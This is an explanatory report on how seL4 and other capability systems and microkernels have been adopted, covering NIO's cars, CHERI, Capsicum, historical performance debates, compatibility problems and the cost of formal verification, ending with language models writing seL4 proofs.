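### seL4 in NIO's cars

The Chinese electric car maker NIO is the only seL4 user whose sales figures give an idea of the scale of deployment. Qu (2024), head of NIO's platform software team, describes the project in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*. Two or three engineers began with a prototype in 2021, and the team later grew to about 40. Because seL4 has no file system or networking, the team had to write both, along with part of the standard interface that Unix programs expect. The first car to use the resulting system, the ONVO L60,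 entered mass production in September 2024.

seL4 runs only part of the car. NIO's software suite, SkyOS, has four kernels for different jobs, and a NIO presentation by Wang identifies one of them, SkyOS-M, as based on seL4. In 2024 NIO used SkyOS-M for body control, which usually means functions such as lights, locks and windows. The kernel for the dashboard screens is a customised Android. Wang also describes SkyOS's hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share one computer, as based on seL4.

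Qu reported that NIO had deployed SkyOS in more than 600,000 vehicles, but that figure is a poor measure of seL4's use, because NIO had shipped the other three kernels since 2022 and SkyOS-M had been in production for only about a month. Later sales are a better guide. Gasgoo's *Onvo, How Will It Support NIO's Second Half?* reports that ONVO delivered about 108,000 cars in 2025, including 64,000 L60s, so probably at least 64,000 new cars had seL4 that year. The number may have been much higher, since Heiser writes that NIO has extended seL4 to updated versions of other models, and ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports that all three of the company's brands now use SkyOS.

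Even so, seL4 runs in only a very small share of cars. BlackBerry's QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable proof, is in over 275 million cars, according to a talk summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). That is about 2,500 times the number of cars ONVO delivered in 2025.

The evidence that these cars run seL4 comes from NIO and from Heiser, who isn't impartial. NIO is a premium member of the seL4 Foundation and sponsors the operating system that Heiser's group is developing. But a car maker would have little to gain from inventing this, and NIO's engineers have discussed the work at several seL4 conferences.

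It is less clear whether the cars run a verified version. Proofcraft calls the mixed-criticality version indispensable for uses such as cars, but nobody had proved that version correct on any processor until June 2026. If NIO chose it, the L60 went on sale with an unverified kernel. Other early users faced a similar problem. When a DARPA project on the proofs began, seL4 supported 29 hardware platforms but the proofs covered only five, according to Gerwin Klein's summary in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). His team then raised the share of Arm platforms with proofs from 13% to 90% in a year.

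The difference matters to product maintainers. In late 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* announced seL4 17.0.0, which fixed security-relevant faults in unverified versions and in code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of these faults. The Foundation advised users to upgrade.

### Control rooms, secret networks and drones

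The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists three commercial products. Kry10's operating system and DornerWorks' design tool are for companies that want to build their own seL4 systems. The third product, MEP's SureVoice Solid, is the core of a voice system that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. MEP chose seL4 to keep the system available around the clock and to keep its functions separate. The Foundation gives no sales figures for any of them.

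The list is incomplete, since many users can't or don't disclose what they build. Heiser says that national-security systems use seL4 but doesn't name them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has studied seL4 since 2016 and, according to its summary for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference, has spent the last few years building products and systems with it. Trustworthy Systems worked with Australia's defence science agency on a device that shows information from several classified networks on one screen. seL4 keeps the networks apart, so a user doesn't need a separate computer for each. Uses like these could be more common than the public record suggests, but they probably don't involve many machines, because few people work with several classified networks at once.

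Military aircraft are a weaker example of seL4 in use than its reputation implies. The drone and helicopter that withstood DARPA's hackers were research vehicles. A later project at Collins Aerospace aims at a product for the armed forces, and *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports its first results. The company's RapidEdge software lets a group of drones carry out a mission with little help from an operator. Engineers ran it unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, with a single connection to the outside. It completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones and behaved as it had in an earlier real flight without seL4.

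Only part of RapidEdge ran on seL4 in that test. The software needs several processor cores, and seL4's multicore support was still under development, so the team ran two of RapidEdge's applications elsewhere in the simulation. Cofer listed multicore support and a move to new flight hardware as future work.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reports that the armed services have taken over many of the agency's formal-methods tools, but that "broad adoption is needed". DARPA has also announced that the US Air Force will use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme. The Air Force could use them to verify other software, so the announcement isn't evidence that the Reaper will run seL4.

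Many other projects are at an earlier stage. The 2026 conference summaries describe a satellite platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police can throw into a building, and an evaluation of seL4 by the engineering company ABB for control systems in energy and transport. The Swiss start-up Neutrality is developing a hypervisor for servers with hundreds of cores, which would take seL4 well beyond the small devices that make up most of its known uses.

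### Fuchsia, Sculpt and IBM's System/38

In May 2021, Google began replacing the Linux-based software on its first Nest Hub, a small smart display, with its Fuchsia operating system. It later did the same for other Nest displays. Owners received Fuchsia as a software update and could hardly tell the difference.

A Fuchsia program reaches the kernel's objects, such as blocks of memory and communication channels, through capabilities called handles. Each program also receives its own set of directories, instead of seeing one file system common to all programs, and it cannot name files outside that set. Fuchsia's kernel, Zircon, has no proof of correctness like seL4's.

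The German company Genode Labs first released Sculpt OS in 2018. It is one of the few capability systems that someone can install on a laptop and use for everyday work, as Genode's own developers do. It can run on several kernels, including seL4. A newly installed program has no access to the network, the screen or stored files until the user connects it to them, whereas a conventional system would grant much of this access automatically. Most of Sculpt's known users are enthusiasts and developers.

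The largest commercial success is the System/38, a computer for medium-sized businesses that IBM announced in 1978. Its programs referred to objects through 16-byte pointers, which the machine protected from forgery with extra marker bits in memory. It also had a single-level store, several years before KeyKOS went into production.

A System/38 pointer could carry access rights itself, or it could leave the machine to check the rights of the user running the program. The design therefore combined capabilities with something closer to access-control lists. Rights inside a pointer were hard to withdraw, the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder had described three years before the launch.

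Trade magazines estimated that IBM sold about 20,000 System/38s in five years. Its successor, the AS/400, came out in 1988, and IBM had shipped nearly half a million by 1997. IBM still sells IBM i, the descendant of the AS/400's operating system. The AS/400 kept the System/38's protected pointers and single-level store, but its pointers no longer carried access rights, the feature that had made the System/38 a capability system.

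### L4 inside phones

Kernels from the L4 family have reached far more people as components. In a presentation, Heiser (2016) lists Qualcomm's modem chips and the security processor in Apple's iPhones as examples. Apple's security documentation confirms that the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects encryption keys and fingerprint and face recognition data, runs a version of L4 customised by Apple. Open Kernel Labs, a company that grew out of Heiser's research group, said in 2012 that its L4 software had shipped in more than 1.5 billion devices, mostly in phone modems.

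These numbers are for other L4 kernels, not seL4, although they are sometimes used to suggest that seL4 is everywhere. The L4 versions in those phones had no proof of correctness, and early members of the family did not use capabilities to control access. The success of L4 in phones shows that manufacturers will use a small kernel for a narrow job on a separate processor, while the rest of the phone still runs iOS or Android.

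### Capsicum: a capability mode for Unix programs

Capsicum adds capabilities to an existing operating system. Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge and colleagues there and at Google published the design in 2010. FreeBSD, a free Unix-style system, has included it since 2012 and enabled it by default since 2014.

Capsicum builds on Unix file descriptors, which already work much like capabilities. It lets a program keep the descriptors it already has and give up the ability to open anything else its user could open.

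Consider tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic. It has to interpret data from strangers, so an attacker may be able to take it over with a malformed packet. With Capsicum, it protects itself in three steps:

1. It opens the network device in the usual way, on its user's authority.
2. It reduces the rights on its descriptors. For example, it can keep the right to write to the terminal but give up the right to read what the user types.
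3. It makes a system call, cap_enter, that puts it in capability mode.

From then on, the kernel refuses any request that relies on a name shared by the whole system. The program can't open a file by its full path, connect to an internet address or send a signal to another process by its ID number. If it holds a descriptor for a directory, it can still open files inside that directory, but it can't use the descriptor to reach files outside it. The program can't leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in capability mode too. An attacker who takes over tcpdump gets the network traffic and the terminal but not the user's documents.

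A program that opens everything it needs at the start requires only small changes to use Capsicum. Watson and colleagues needed about 100 lines of code to use it in the Chromium web browser, which already divided its work among several processes. Other programs need more help. For example, tcpdump normally looks up the names of the computers whose traffic it displays. Those lookups fail in capability mode, so FreeBSD later added a helper service to do them.

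Capsicum protects only programs whose developers have added calls to it, and everything else on FreeBSD keeps its ambient authority. Google engineers adapted it for Linux, but the kernel's maintainers never accepted it. The designers of WASI, a standard interface for running WebAssembly programs outside a browser, drew on Capsicum. WASI likewise gives a program access to particular directories instead of the whole file system.

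### CHERI: capabilities in the processor

Watson also helped lead CHERI, a project that Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010. Capsicum limits what a whole program can reach, and CHERI applies the same idea to every pointer inside a program.

In languages such as C, a pointer is just a number that gives a location in memory. Suppose a program has a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1015. If a bug makes the program read from address 1016, an ordinary processor returns whatever is there, perhaps part of a password. Attackers have exploited errors like this for decades.

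CHERI replaces the 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit capability that contains:

- the address, in this case 1000
- the bounds, from 1000 up to but not including 1016
- the permissions, such as reading and writing but not running the contents as code

An extra bit, the validity tag, sits outside the 128 bits, where ordinary instructions can't set it. Whenever the program uses the capability, the processor checks the tag, the bounds and the permissions. The read from address 1016 fails the bounds check, and the processor stops the program before it gets any data.

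As on seL4, a program can derive new capabilities but can't give them more authority than the original. It could make one for the first eight bytes of the buffer and pass it to a less trusted part of the program, which can't extend the bounds or restore a removed permission. If an attacker writes 128 bits that look exactly like a capability, the processor clears the tag because the bits were written as ordinary data, so they can't be used as a capability.

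The bounds don't prevent every memory error. If a program releases the buffer and something else then uses that memory, an old capability for the buffer would still pass all three checks, so the operating system has to search memory for such capabilities and clear their tags. CHERI also doesn't catch mistakes in a program's logic, such as sending data to the wrong customer.

Microsoft's security staff estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. Microsoft had said that such flaws made up about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year, so this would be a little under half of the total. The staff reviewed the flaws on paper and didn't attack working CHERI machines, but Microsoft doesn't sell processors and had no obvious reason to exaggerate CHERI's benefits.

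The UK government put £70 million into a programme to test the technology, and Arm built a prototype processor called Morello, which it presented as an experiment rather than a product. Morello is a modified version of one of Arm's server processors, so it could run full operating systems and large applications. The first boards went to researchers and companies in January 2022.

Morello's slowdown depends heavily on the program. In early tests by the Cambridge team, a set of standard benchmarks ran about 15% slower on average with full CHERI protection. Programs that use many pointers slow down most, because each pointer takes up twice as much memory. The team attributed much of the slowdown to shortcuts in the prototype and projected that a mature design would slow programs by roughly 2% to 3%. No one has yet built such a processor to test that projection, and the team has an interest in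 CHERI's success.

Codasip introduced a CHERI processor core in 2023 for other chip makers to license. In 2024, SCI Semiconductor announced a family of small controllers based on CHERIoT, Microsoft's version of CHERI for embedded devices. The CHERI Alliance now promotes the technology. Plans to combine it with verified kernels are more tentative. At the 2026 seL4 conference, the Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, which promotes verified software, said it would assemble starter kits from existing systems such as Genode, seL4 and CHERI.

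| System | Year | Where used | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/38 | 1978 | Business computers | Whole system, but its successor dropped access rights in pointers |
| L4 family | 2000s onwards | Phone modems, Apple's Secure Enclave | Part, without seL4's proof |
| Capsicum | 2012 | FreeBSD | Part |
| Sculpt OS | 2018 | PCs, mainly of developers and enthusiasts | Whole system |
| Fuchsia | 2021 | Google's Nest displays | Whole system |
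| CHERI | 2022 | Morello research boards, later some commercial designs | Idea borrowed |
| seL4 at NIO | 2024 | Electric cars | Whole system, alongside other kernels |
| seL4 at MEP | By 2025 | Air traffic and maritime communications | Whole system |
| seL4 at Collins Aerospace | 2025 | Simulated drone missions | Not yet in service |

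## Were they too slow, too incompatible or too hard to use?

Engineers usually say that few people adopted capability systems and microkernels because they are slow, lack software, or are hard to build with. The complaint about speed is the oldest, and it spread in large part because of a processor that Intel began planning in the mid-1970s.

### The Intel 432

The iAPX 432 had capabilities built into its hardware. The processor checked every memory access against the boundaries of the object being accessed and the rights of the running program. Running programs and processors were also objects. The project cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars, and the 432 sold badly. In simple tests it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the period.

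Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, tried to separate the causes of the processor's slowness. They used a simulator that recorded what the processor did in each cycle, and found several faults that had little to do with capabilities. The compiler hardly optimised its output, so programs repeated slow calculations. The processor had no data cache and no registers for a program's data, so it had to fetch almost everything from memory over a slow connection and spent 25% to 40% of its time waiting.

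Protection slowed programs on the 432 mainly through procedure calls. Programs constantly call small procedures, and the 432 set up a new protected context for every call, whether or not the program needed one. Colwell and colleagues estimated that Dhrystone, a standard test program, would have run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate.

Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises a later version of this analysis, which attributed a loss of 25% to 35% of the processor's throughput to the compiler and another 5% to 10% to the instruction set. The researchers expected the 432's treatment of objects to make it two to three times slower even with these faults corrected and registers and wider connections added. That penalty is serious, but far smaller than the gap that made the 432 notorious. Colwell wrote in 1995 that the chip was slow "because it got some basic things wrong".

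Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, admires the analysis but thinks it is too lenient on the designers. In his view, Intel left out the registers and caches because the circuits for objects used up space on the chip. If he is right, the capabilities caused the other faults too. This is plausible for chips of that era but would not apply to modern ones, since Arm's Morello has caches, registers and capability checks on a single chip.

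In May 2026, Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* reported a test on a real 432. A hobbyist built a computer around the processor and used it to calculate 2,048 digits of pi. An Intel 8086, the ancestor of today's PC processors, took 2.5 times as long. The hobbyist wrote the 432's code by hand, so the result supports Colwell's criticism of the compiler. But the program ran in a single protected context, so the test gives almost no evidence of how slow protected calls were.

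Morello's developers met a milder version of the same problem. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial measured performance results on Morello and ABI variations*, Arm had sized the queues that hold data on its way to memory to fit ordinary pointers, which are half as wide as capabilities. After the developers had fixed another flaw, larger queues removed roughly 23% of the remaining overhead. Early measurements of a new kind of processor can easily mix overhead inherent in the idea with overhead from an immature design.

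### Mach and Liedtke's faster messages

Microkernels had a speed problem with or without capabilities. A Linux program that reads a file makes one request to the kernel. On a microkernel, the file system and the disk driver are separate programs, so the same request takes several messages, and the processor has to switch from one program's memory to another's each time. Mach, which popularised microkernels in the 1980s, did this slowly. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues recall in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) that developers of such systems moved services back into the kernel to speed them up, and that IBM's Mach-based Workplace OS became an expensive failure.

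Jochen Liedtke, a researcher at Germany's national computer science centre, thought the slowness was avoidable. In *Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (1993), he first calculated the minimum time a message could take on a 50 MHz Intel 486. Entering the kernel, switching to the receiver's memory and leaving again needed at least 20 instructions, which took 127 cycles. The processor also had to reload at least five address translations at 9 cycles each. The minimum was therefore 172 cycles, or about 3.5 microseconds, while microkernels of the time typically took about 100.

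Liedtke rebuilt the messaging code of his own microkernel, L3, and got a short message down to 250 cycles, or 5 microseconds. No single trick was responsible, but two of the changes show the approach:

- A program could send a message and start waiting for the answer in one system call. A request and its reply then took two calls instead of four, which saved about 4 microseconds.
- The kernel copied each message once. Most microkernels copied it from the sender into the kernel and then from the kernel to the receiver. L3 briefly mapped the receiver's memory into a window that only the kernel could use, and copied the message straight there.

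L3 delivered 8-byte messages 22 times as fast as Mach, but 4-kilobyte messages only 3 times as fast. The advantage shrank because, by Liedtke's figures, copying n bytes took about 20 + 0.75n cycles. A 4-kilobyte message therefore needed more than 3,000 cycles for copying alone, and no redesign of the kernel could remove that.

L3 had no capabilities. A program that received a request usually used the sender's identity to decide whether to allow it. But the work on L3 showed that an operating system split into many programs need not be slow, and seL4 later combined fast messages with capabilities.

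Härtig, Hohmuth and colleagues (1997), in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems*, ran Linux as an ordinary program on L4, the successor to L3, and measured how much work it could do under a heavy mixed load. Its maximum throughput was 5% lower than that of Linux running directly on the hardware. On a version of Mach, the loss was five times as large when Linux ran inside the kernel and seven times as large when it ran outside.

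By then, according to Härtig and colleagues, operating system researchers had almost completely abandoned pure microkernels because the systems of the 1980s and early 1990s were slow. Faster kernels had not changed microkernels' reputation for slowness. The new results did not convince the Linux developer Ingo Molnar. A month after the conference, he called the paper "largely misleading" on the Linux kernel mailing list, because he saw L4 as little more than a library for passing on system calls. He had a point about the test's scope, because all of Linux's services ran together in one program, so the 5% did not include the cost of separating them.

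### LionsOS against Linux

LionsOS, which Heiser's group is building on seL4, does separate them. An incoming network packet passes through a driver, then a program that works out which application it is for, and usually a third program that copies it into that application's memory. In his conference talk *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?*, Heiser (2025) counts about ten switches between programs for each packet that LionsOS receives and sends back, compared with two on Linux.

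Heiser and colleagues tested Linux and LionsOS by sending packets from another computer at an increasing rate and having the system under test return each one. On a single 1 GHz Arm core with a 1-gigabit network card, Linux levelled off at about 500 megabits per second because the core was fully busy. LionsOS reached the card's full gigabit with about a third of the core unused, and its packets came back three to ten times sooner. On one core of an Intel server processor with a 10-gigabit card, Linux ran out of processor time at 4 gigabits per second, while LionsOS handled the full load.

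To test how much the switches mattered, the researchers added 3,585 cycles of delay to every system call, imitating Zircon, the much slower kernel in Google's Fuchsia. LionsOS still kept up with the network, but only just. Under heavy load, each program handles up to two dozen packets before the processor switches to the next program, so the time spent switching is spread across those packets. LionsOS also runs much less code per packet than Linux.

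The developers ran these tests themselves, and few real servers only return packets. Linux was better at opening many small files because it caches the locations of files in a directory, which LionsOS does not yet do. Not every modular system is fast. Genode, the framework behind Sculpt OS, peaked at about 100 megabits per second on the same Arm board, and advice from Genode's staff did not improve the result.

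Message overhead is also still disputed for general-purpose computers. Huawei's engineers considered it too high in HongMeng, a microkernel used in phones, and moved some services back into the kernel, which has 90,000 lines, nine times as many as seL4. Heiser and colleagues dispute that messages are still a bottleneck, but accept that phones may be harder to serve than the embedded devices LionsOS is for.

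Speed was an obstacle in the 1980s, when computer makers and researchers were choosing the designs that later became standard, but it explains much less of the low adoption after the mid-1990s. Shapiro's tests of EROS found it about as fast as Linux or faster on most basic operations, yet few people used it. *safeL4* (2026), which presents a rival design that separates programs through a safe programming language instead of hardware, describes seL4 as having the fastest messages of any hardware-based microkernel. Google still put Zircon in its Nest displays, although a message and its reply take 8,157 cycles on Zircon and 986 on seL4.

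### The 1999 argument about Unix software

When Shapiro introduced EROS to Linux developers in June 1999, he said that electronic commerce would need a system like it, in which users who distrust each other can still collaborate in ways they control. Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, replied that his first thought had been "This is how to do GNU Hurd right". He had read most of the documentation and did not think EROS was a bad concept, but he had questions about how well it worked.

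Theodore Ts'o, another leading Linux developer, raised a more awkward problem the next day. Most Unix software relies on POSIX, a standard set of system calls. Ts'o wrote that in a capability system, a program that called open() to open a file would also have to specify which capability it was using. The same would apply to deleting and renaming files and to accepting network connections.

Ts'o thought this was very good for security, because a program could no longer use an administrator's powers by accident. But it would break all the existing Unix tools, including the GNU utilities and the X window system. Linux had become popular quickly, partly because it could reuse those tools. A capability system could add a compatibility layer to run them, but programs inside the layer would get none of the benefits of capabilities. Its supporters would therefore have to persuade application programmers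 everywhere to rewrite their software.

Intel's customers had already run into this problem with capability hardware. In *iAPX432*, an online discussion, a former student recalls that Intel gave the University of California, Santa Barbara some systems built on its 432 processor in about 1981. A seminar tried to find a use for them and failed. The department couldn't write all the system software from scratch, and nobody could see how to port Unix to a machine that addressed memory through capabilities.

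Ts'o somewhat overstated the choice between old programs and new ones. Unix systems later added versions of several of these calls that take a directory's descriptor as an extra argument, and Capsicum lets programmers use them to convert one program at a time. However, this works because FreeBSD is still an ordinary Unix system, whereas a new operating system can't attract users with a handful of converted programs.

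### Old software in a virtual machine

Developers today usually get around the incompatibility by running a complete copy of Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Existing programs run without changes, but they and the copy of Linux remain vulnerable to the same attacks as before.

Suppose a small company runs two Linux virtual machines on seL4, one for payroll and one for email and web browsing. An employee opens a malicious attachment, and the attacker takes over the email program. Linux lets that program read every file its user can read, so the attacker gets the contracts and saved passwords in the same virtual machine. seL4 can stop the attacker from reaching the payroll, but it can't control which files each program opens inside a Linux virtual machine.

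The company could run each program in its own virtual machine, but each one would need memory for another copy of Linux. Heiser and colleagues found that even a virtual machine for a single device driver used 70 megabytes by default, although careful trimming got one down to 12. Someone would also have to decide which files and connections the programs may share, which is much of the work of dividing a system into confined parts. Each part would still contain a full Linux kernel.

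Asterinas, a new kernel written in Rust, keeps Linux's interface but reduces the amount of kernel code that has to be trusted to prevent memory errors. This makes the kernel harder to attack without requiring anyone to rewrite applications, but an unmodified Linux program can still be a confused deputy. *Asterinas* (2025) reports that the kernel scored 8% better than Linux on average in tests of basic operations, partly because it omits some of Linux's features, such as network congestion control.

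Incompatibility is the strongest technical explanation for PCs, servers and phones, where people expect to run software from thousands of developers. Adding compatibility didn't help much, because users who ran only their existing software gained little of the security that would have justified switching. This was true of Unix programs on KeyKOS and of ordinary Linux software on the version of Linux that ran on L4. Compatibility mattered less for Google's Nest displays, since Google supplied the software and could adapt it. It should matter less for most embedded devices too, yet seL4 has also spread slowly there.

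### The assembly language of operating systems

Heiser and colleagues blame that slow spread mainly on how little seL4 provides. They call it the "assembly language of operating systems". Assembly language, in which programmers write out a processor's individual instructions, gives complete control, but few people would choose to write a large application in it.

*seL4 in Australia*, an overview by the kernel's developers, illustrates the problem with about the simplest useful system, in which one process sends requests to another. Even this system needs about 50 kernel objects, including each process's thread, CNodes and page tables, and an endpoint that connects the two processes. One process needs a capability to send through the endpoint and the other needs one to receive from it, which allows messages in only one direction. On Linux, a programmer can start a second process and connect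 it to the first with a few system calls, and the kernel creates everything else.

On seL4, the developer's own code has to create these objects and keep track of them. Memory is especially awkward to manage. To give a process another page, a program may first have to create a page table, which itself takes up memory, and it needs more memory to record what it has handed out. If it runs out at the wrong moment, it may not have the memory it needs to get more. The same design makes seL4's isolation easier to prove, so the kernel's developers can't simply drop it.

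The developer must then supply the file system, network software and drivers. This can be a lot of work, and at NIO it took a team of about 40 engineers. The seL4 developers had expected companies and volunteers to build the missing parts, but Heiser conceded in a 2025 talk that they "did not deliver a secure OS". Designing well on seL4 took expertise that few people outside his group and its former members had. He added that the group itself produced some poor designs, and that its complicated build system didn't help.

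Better tools were not enough. The group's earlier framework, CAmkES, let developers describe a system as components and the connections between them, then generated the communication code and the list of capabilities. This hid many of the 50 objects, but developers still had to find or write the drivers and services that went into the components.

Heiser and colleagues report that companies apparently abandoned a number of seL4 projects a few years after starting them. They don't name or count the projects, and a company can drop a project for other reasons, such as money, staff changes or a cancelled product. Heiser also has a reason to blame difficulty, since LionsOS is his group's answer to it. But his account is more credible because he is criticising his own group's work, and NIO's experience supports it. Difficulty probably explains more about seL4's slow start in embedded devices than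 speed or compatibility does. It explains less about KeyKOS, on which one developer built a version of Unix in six months.

### A fixed design and small drivers

LionsOS makes seL4 easier to use mainly by giving up flexibility. The designer lists a system's components in a file, along with the memory each may use and the connections between them. Microkit's tools then generate the system calls that create the kernel objects and hand out the capabilities. The components and connections stay fixed while the system runs, although the designer can leave places for programs to be loaded later.

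Each component is a simple program that does one job. It waits for an event, handles it and waits again. A network driver, for instance, only translates between a particular network card and a standard interface. Other components share the card among applications and copy packets. The driver handles the addresses of packets but can't access their contents, so an attacker who took it over couldn't simply read the traffic from memory.

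This makes drivers much shorter than the ones in Linux:

| Network hardware | LionsOS driver | Linux driver |
|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX8 (Arm), 1 gigabit | 569 lines | 4,775 lines |
| Amlogic S905X3 (Arm), 1 gigabit | 397 lines | 10,678 lines |
| Intel (x86), 10 gigabit | 668 lines | 3,019 lines |

A second-year student wrote the i.MX8 driver less than 18 months after writing her first program. Comparing driver sizes is somewhat unfair to Linux, because its drivers probably support more features and LionsOS does some of the work outside the driver. But in the group's payment terminal, the components that share the network card and copy packets came to only 361 lines. Adding them to the i.MX8 driver gives 930 lines, still about a fifth of the size of the Linux driver.

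For devices that don't need to be fast, developers can put a Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Heiser and colleagues say this takes a few weeks for each type of device, after which other Linux drivers of the same type work too. The driver keeps its Linux bugs, but an attacker who exploits one gets only that virtual machine and whatever the device can reach.

Some of the difficulty has moved into the signals between components. If a driver puts a packet in a queue just as the next component is about to go to sleep, both could wait forever. The developers use a model checker, a program that searches every possible order of events, to find such mistakes.

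By 2025 LionsOS was running the payment terminal and seL4's own website. Its fixed design suits machines like these, whose makers know in advance what software the machines will run, but not laptops, phones or cloud servers, where people install and start programs the designer didn't know about. Heiser's group has begun work on a general-purpose system for those devices, which he said in April 2025 was in "very early days".

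## What does a proof cost, and has AI lowered the price?

Heiser's group wants to verify LionsOS one component at a time, so its prospects depend partly on what a proof costs. Published figures for seL4's proofs range from under 10 to 25 person-years, and from about $200 to $440 per line of code. The figures differ mostly because people counted different things.

### What seL4's proofs cost

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 person-years for the whole seL4 project up to the first complete proof in 2009. That includes designing, documenting and writing the kernel, and building new tools and proof libraries. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the verification at about 20 person-years. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, a summary of the original 2009 paper, gives about 11 for the proof work specific to seL4. That leaves about nine for research,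 tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team estimates that doing the whole project again would take under 10 person-years.

The 2009 proof had 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a working day. The team then added security proofs and support for more processors, and the proofs grew to about 500,000 lines by 2015 and more than 600,000 by 2017, while the kernel stayed at around 10,000.

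Potts and colleagues put the correctness proof at $362 per line of code and the security proofs at another $78. The security proofs were cheaper because they could build on the correctness proof. They expected another similar project to cost about half as much, which is the source of the $200 figure. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by one of seL4's developers, gives a total of less than $400 per line for design, programming and proof, excluding the one-off cost of tools.

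The cost per line depends heavily on which work is counted. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, seL4's 8,700 lines cost roughly $575 each counting all 25 person-years of work, but only about $250 each counting just the 11 spent on the proof itself.

How much more this costs than ordinary software depends on the software. According to the 2016 post, seL4 cost only two to three times as much per line as Pistachio, an earlier microkernel from a similar university team. Klein and colleagues estimate that verified code costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems.

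seL4 looks cheap beside conventional high-assurance certification. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, has seven levels. An industry rule of thumb puts the sixth at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size. That level requires only a partly formal model of the design and an informal argument that the code matches it. Even the seventh requires proof only down to a detailed design, not to the code.

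The comparison is between a measured project and a rule of thumb, and it comes from seL4's developers and General Dynamics, which planned to use seL4 in its products. A proof also doesn't come with a certificate, so a company whose customers insist on one still has to pay for an evaluation, although the proof may supply some of the evidence.

### Why effort grows faster than the system

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for a way to predict the length of a proof by examining 15,018 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other big Isabelle projects. It measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of definitions it relied on. Proof length grew with the square of that size, so a statement that relies on twice as many definitions needs a proof about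 four times as long.

Earlier work by the same group found that the time people spend on a proof is roughly proportional to its length. Together, the two results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and Heiser bases his case for small kernels on this rule.

The evidence for the rule has some gaps. The researchers measured each statement without counting definitions that its proof never used, and the correlation is usually much weaker when those definitions are counted. Someone planning a project would have to guess which definitions the proof would not use. Klein and colleagues also concede that the size of a lemma's statement may not track the size of a whole specification. They cite a later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. Only about 50 fit the pattern well, though software verification was strongly represented among those.

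If the rule holds even approximately, dividing a system into modules reduces the effort of verifying it. Suppose a module whose specification has n definitions takes n² units of effort to verify. Splitting it into k equal modules reduces the total to k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so ten modules should take a tenth of the effort.

Real systems gain less because their modules have to work together. Each module's specification must also describe what that module requires of the others, and someone has to prove that these requirements are met. The table below uses invented numbers, in which the original specification has 100 definitions, each module needs five more to describe its interface, and the final proof has to cover all the interface definitions at once.

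| Number of modules | Effort on the modules | Effort on fitting them together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interfaces) | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 625 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 4,750 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

Splitting the system into ten modules now saves about half the effort instead of nine tenths, and splitting it into twenty takes more effort than leaving it whole. A summary in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference programme describes a small case of this extra work. To verify a network driver for a system built on seL4, engineers at the research company Galois had to replace the kernel's system calls with stand-ins and write minimal specifications for them.

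A kernel is particularly hard to verify in pieces because its parts share so much data and its invariants must hold across all of them. Programs outside the kernel are easier to verify separately, since seL4 prevents them from altering one another's memory.

### When the code changes

Potts and colleagues count maintenance as an advantage of formal proof. Developers can rerun the proof after a change, and it will fail if the change broke a guarantee. Conventional certification requires an expensive new review each time.

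When the code changes, someone has to repair the proof, which can fail even if the new code is correct, because the old argument no longer matches it. New hardware also creates proof work. When Proofcraft extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, it had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units for the first time. Their contents can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches programs, which the existing proof techniques couldn't handle. Sison reported that work on time protection had repeatedly broken seL4's correctness proofs until his group changed its approach.

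None of the prices above includes this work. Klein and colleagues studied only the initial development of the proofs, so their figures don't show what it costs to keep a verified kernel up to date for ten years.

### AI on seL4's own theorems

Language models seem well suited to writing proofs, because the proof assistant rejects invalid ones. Researchers have tested this by asking models to write new proofs of seL4 theorems that people have already proved.

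Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to write a whole proof in one go. They extracted about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs and recorded what remained to be proved before and after each one. A language model then wrote an explanation of what each step achieved. They trained the small model on these examples so that it would explain every step of the proofs it wrote. The finished system, AutoReal, writes each proof without consulting Isabelle, which then checks the result. A theorem counts as proved if any of up to 256 attempts passes.

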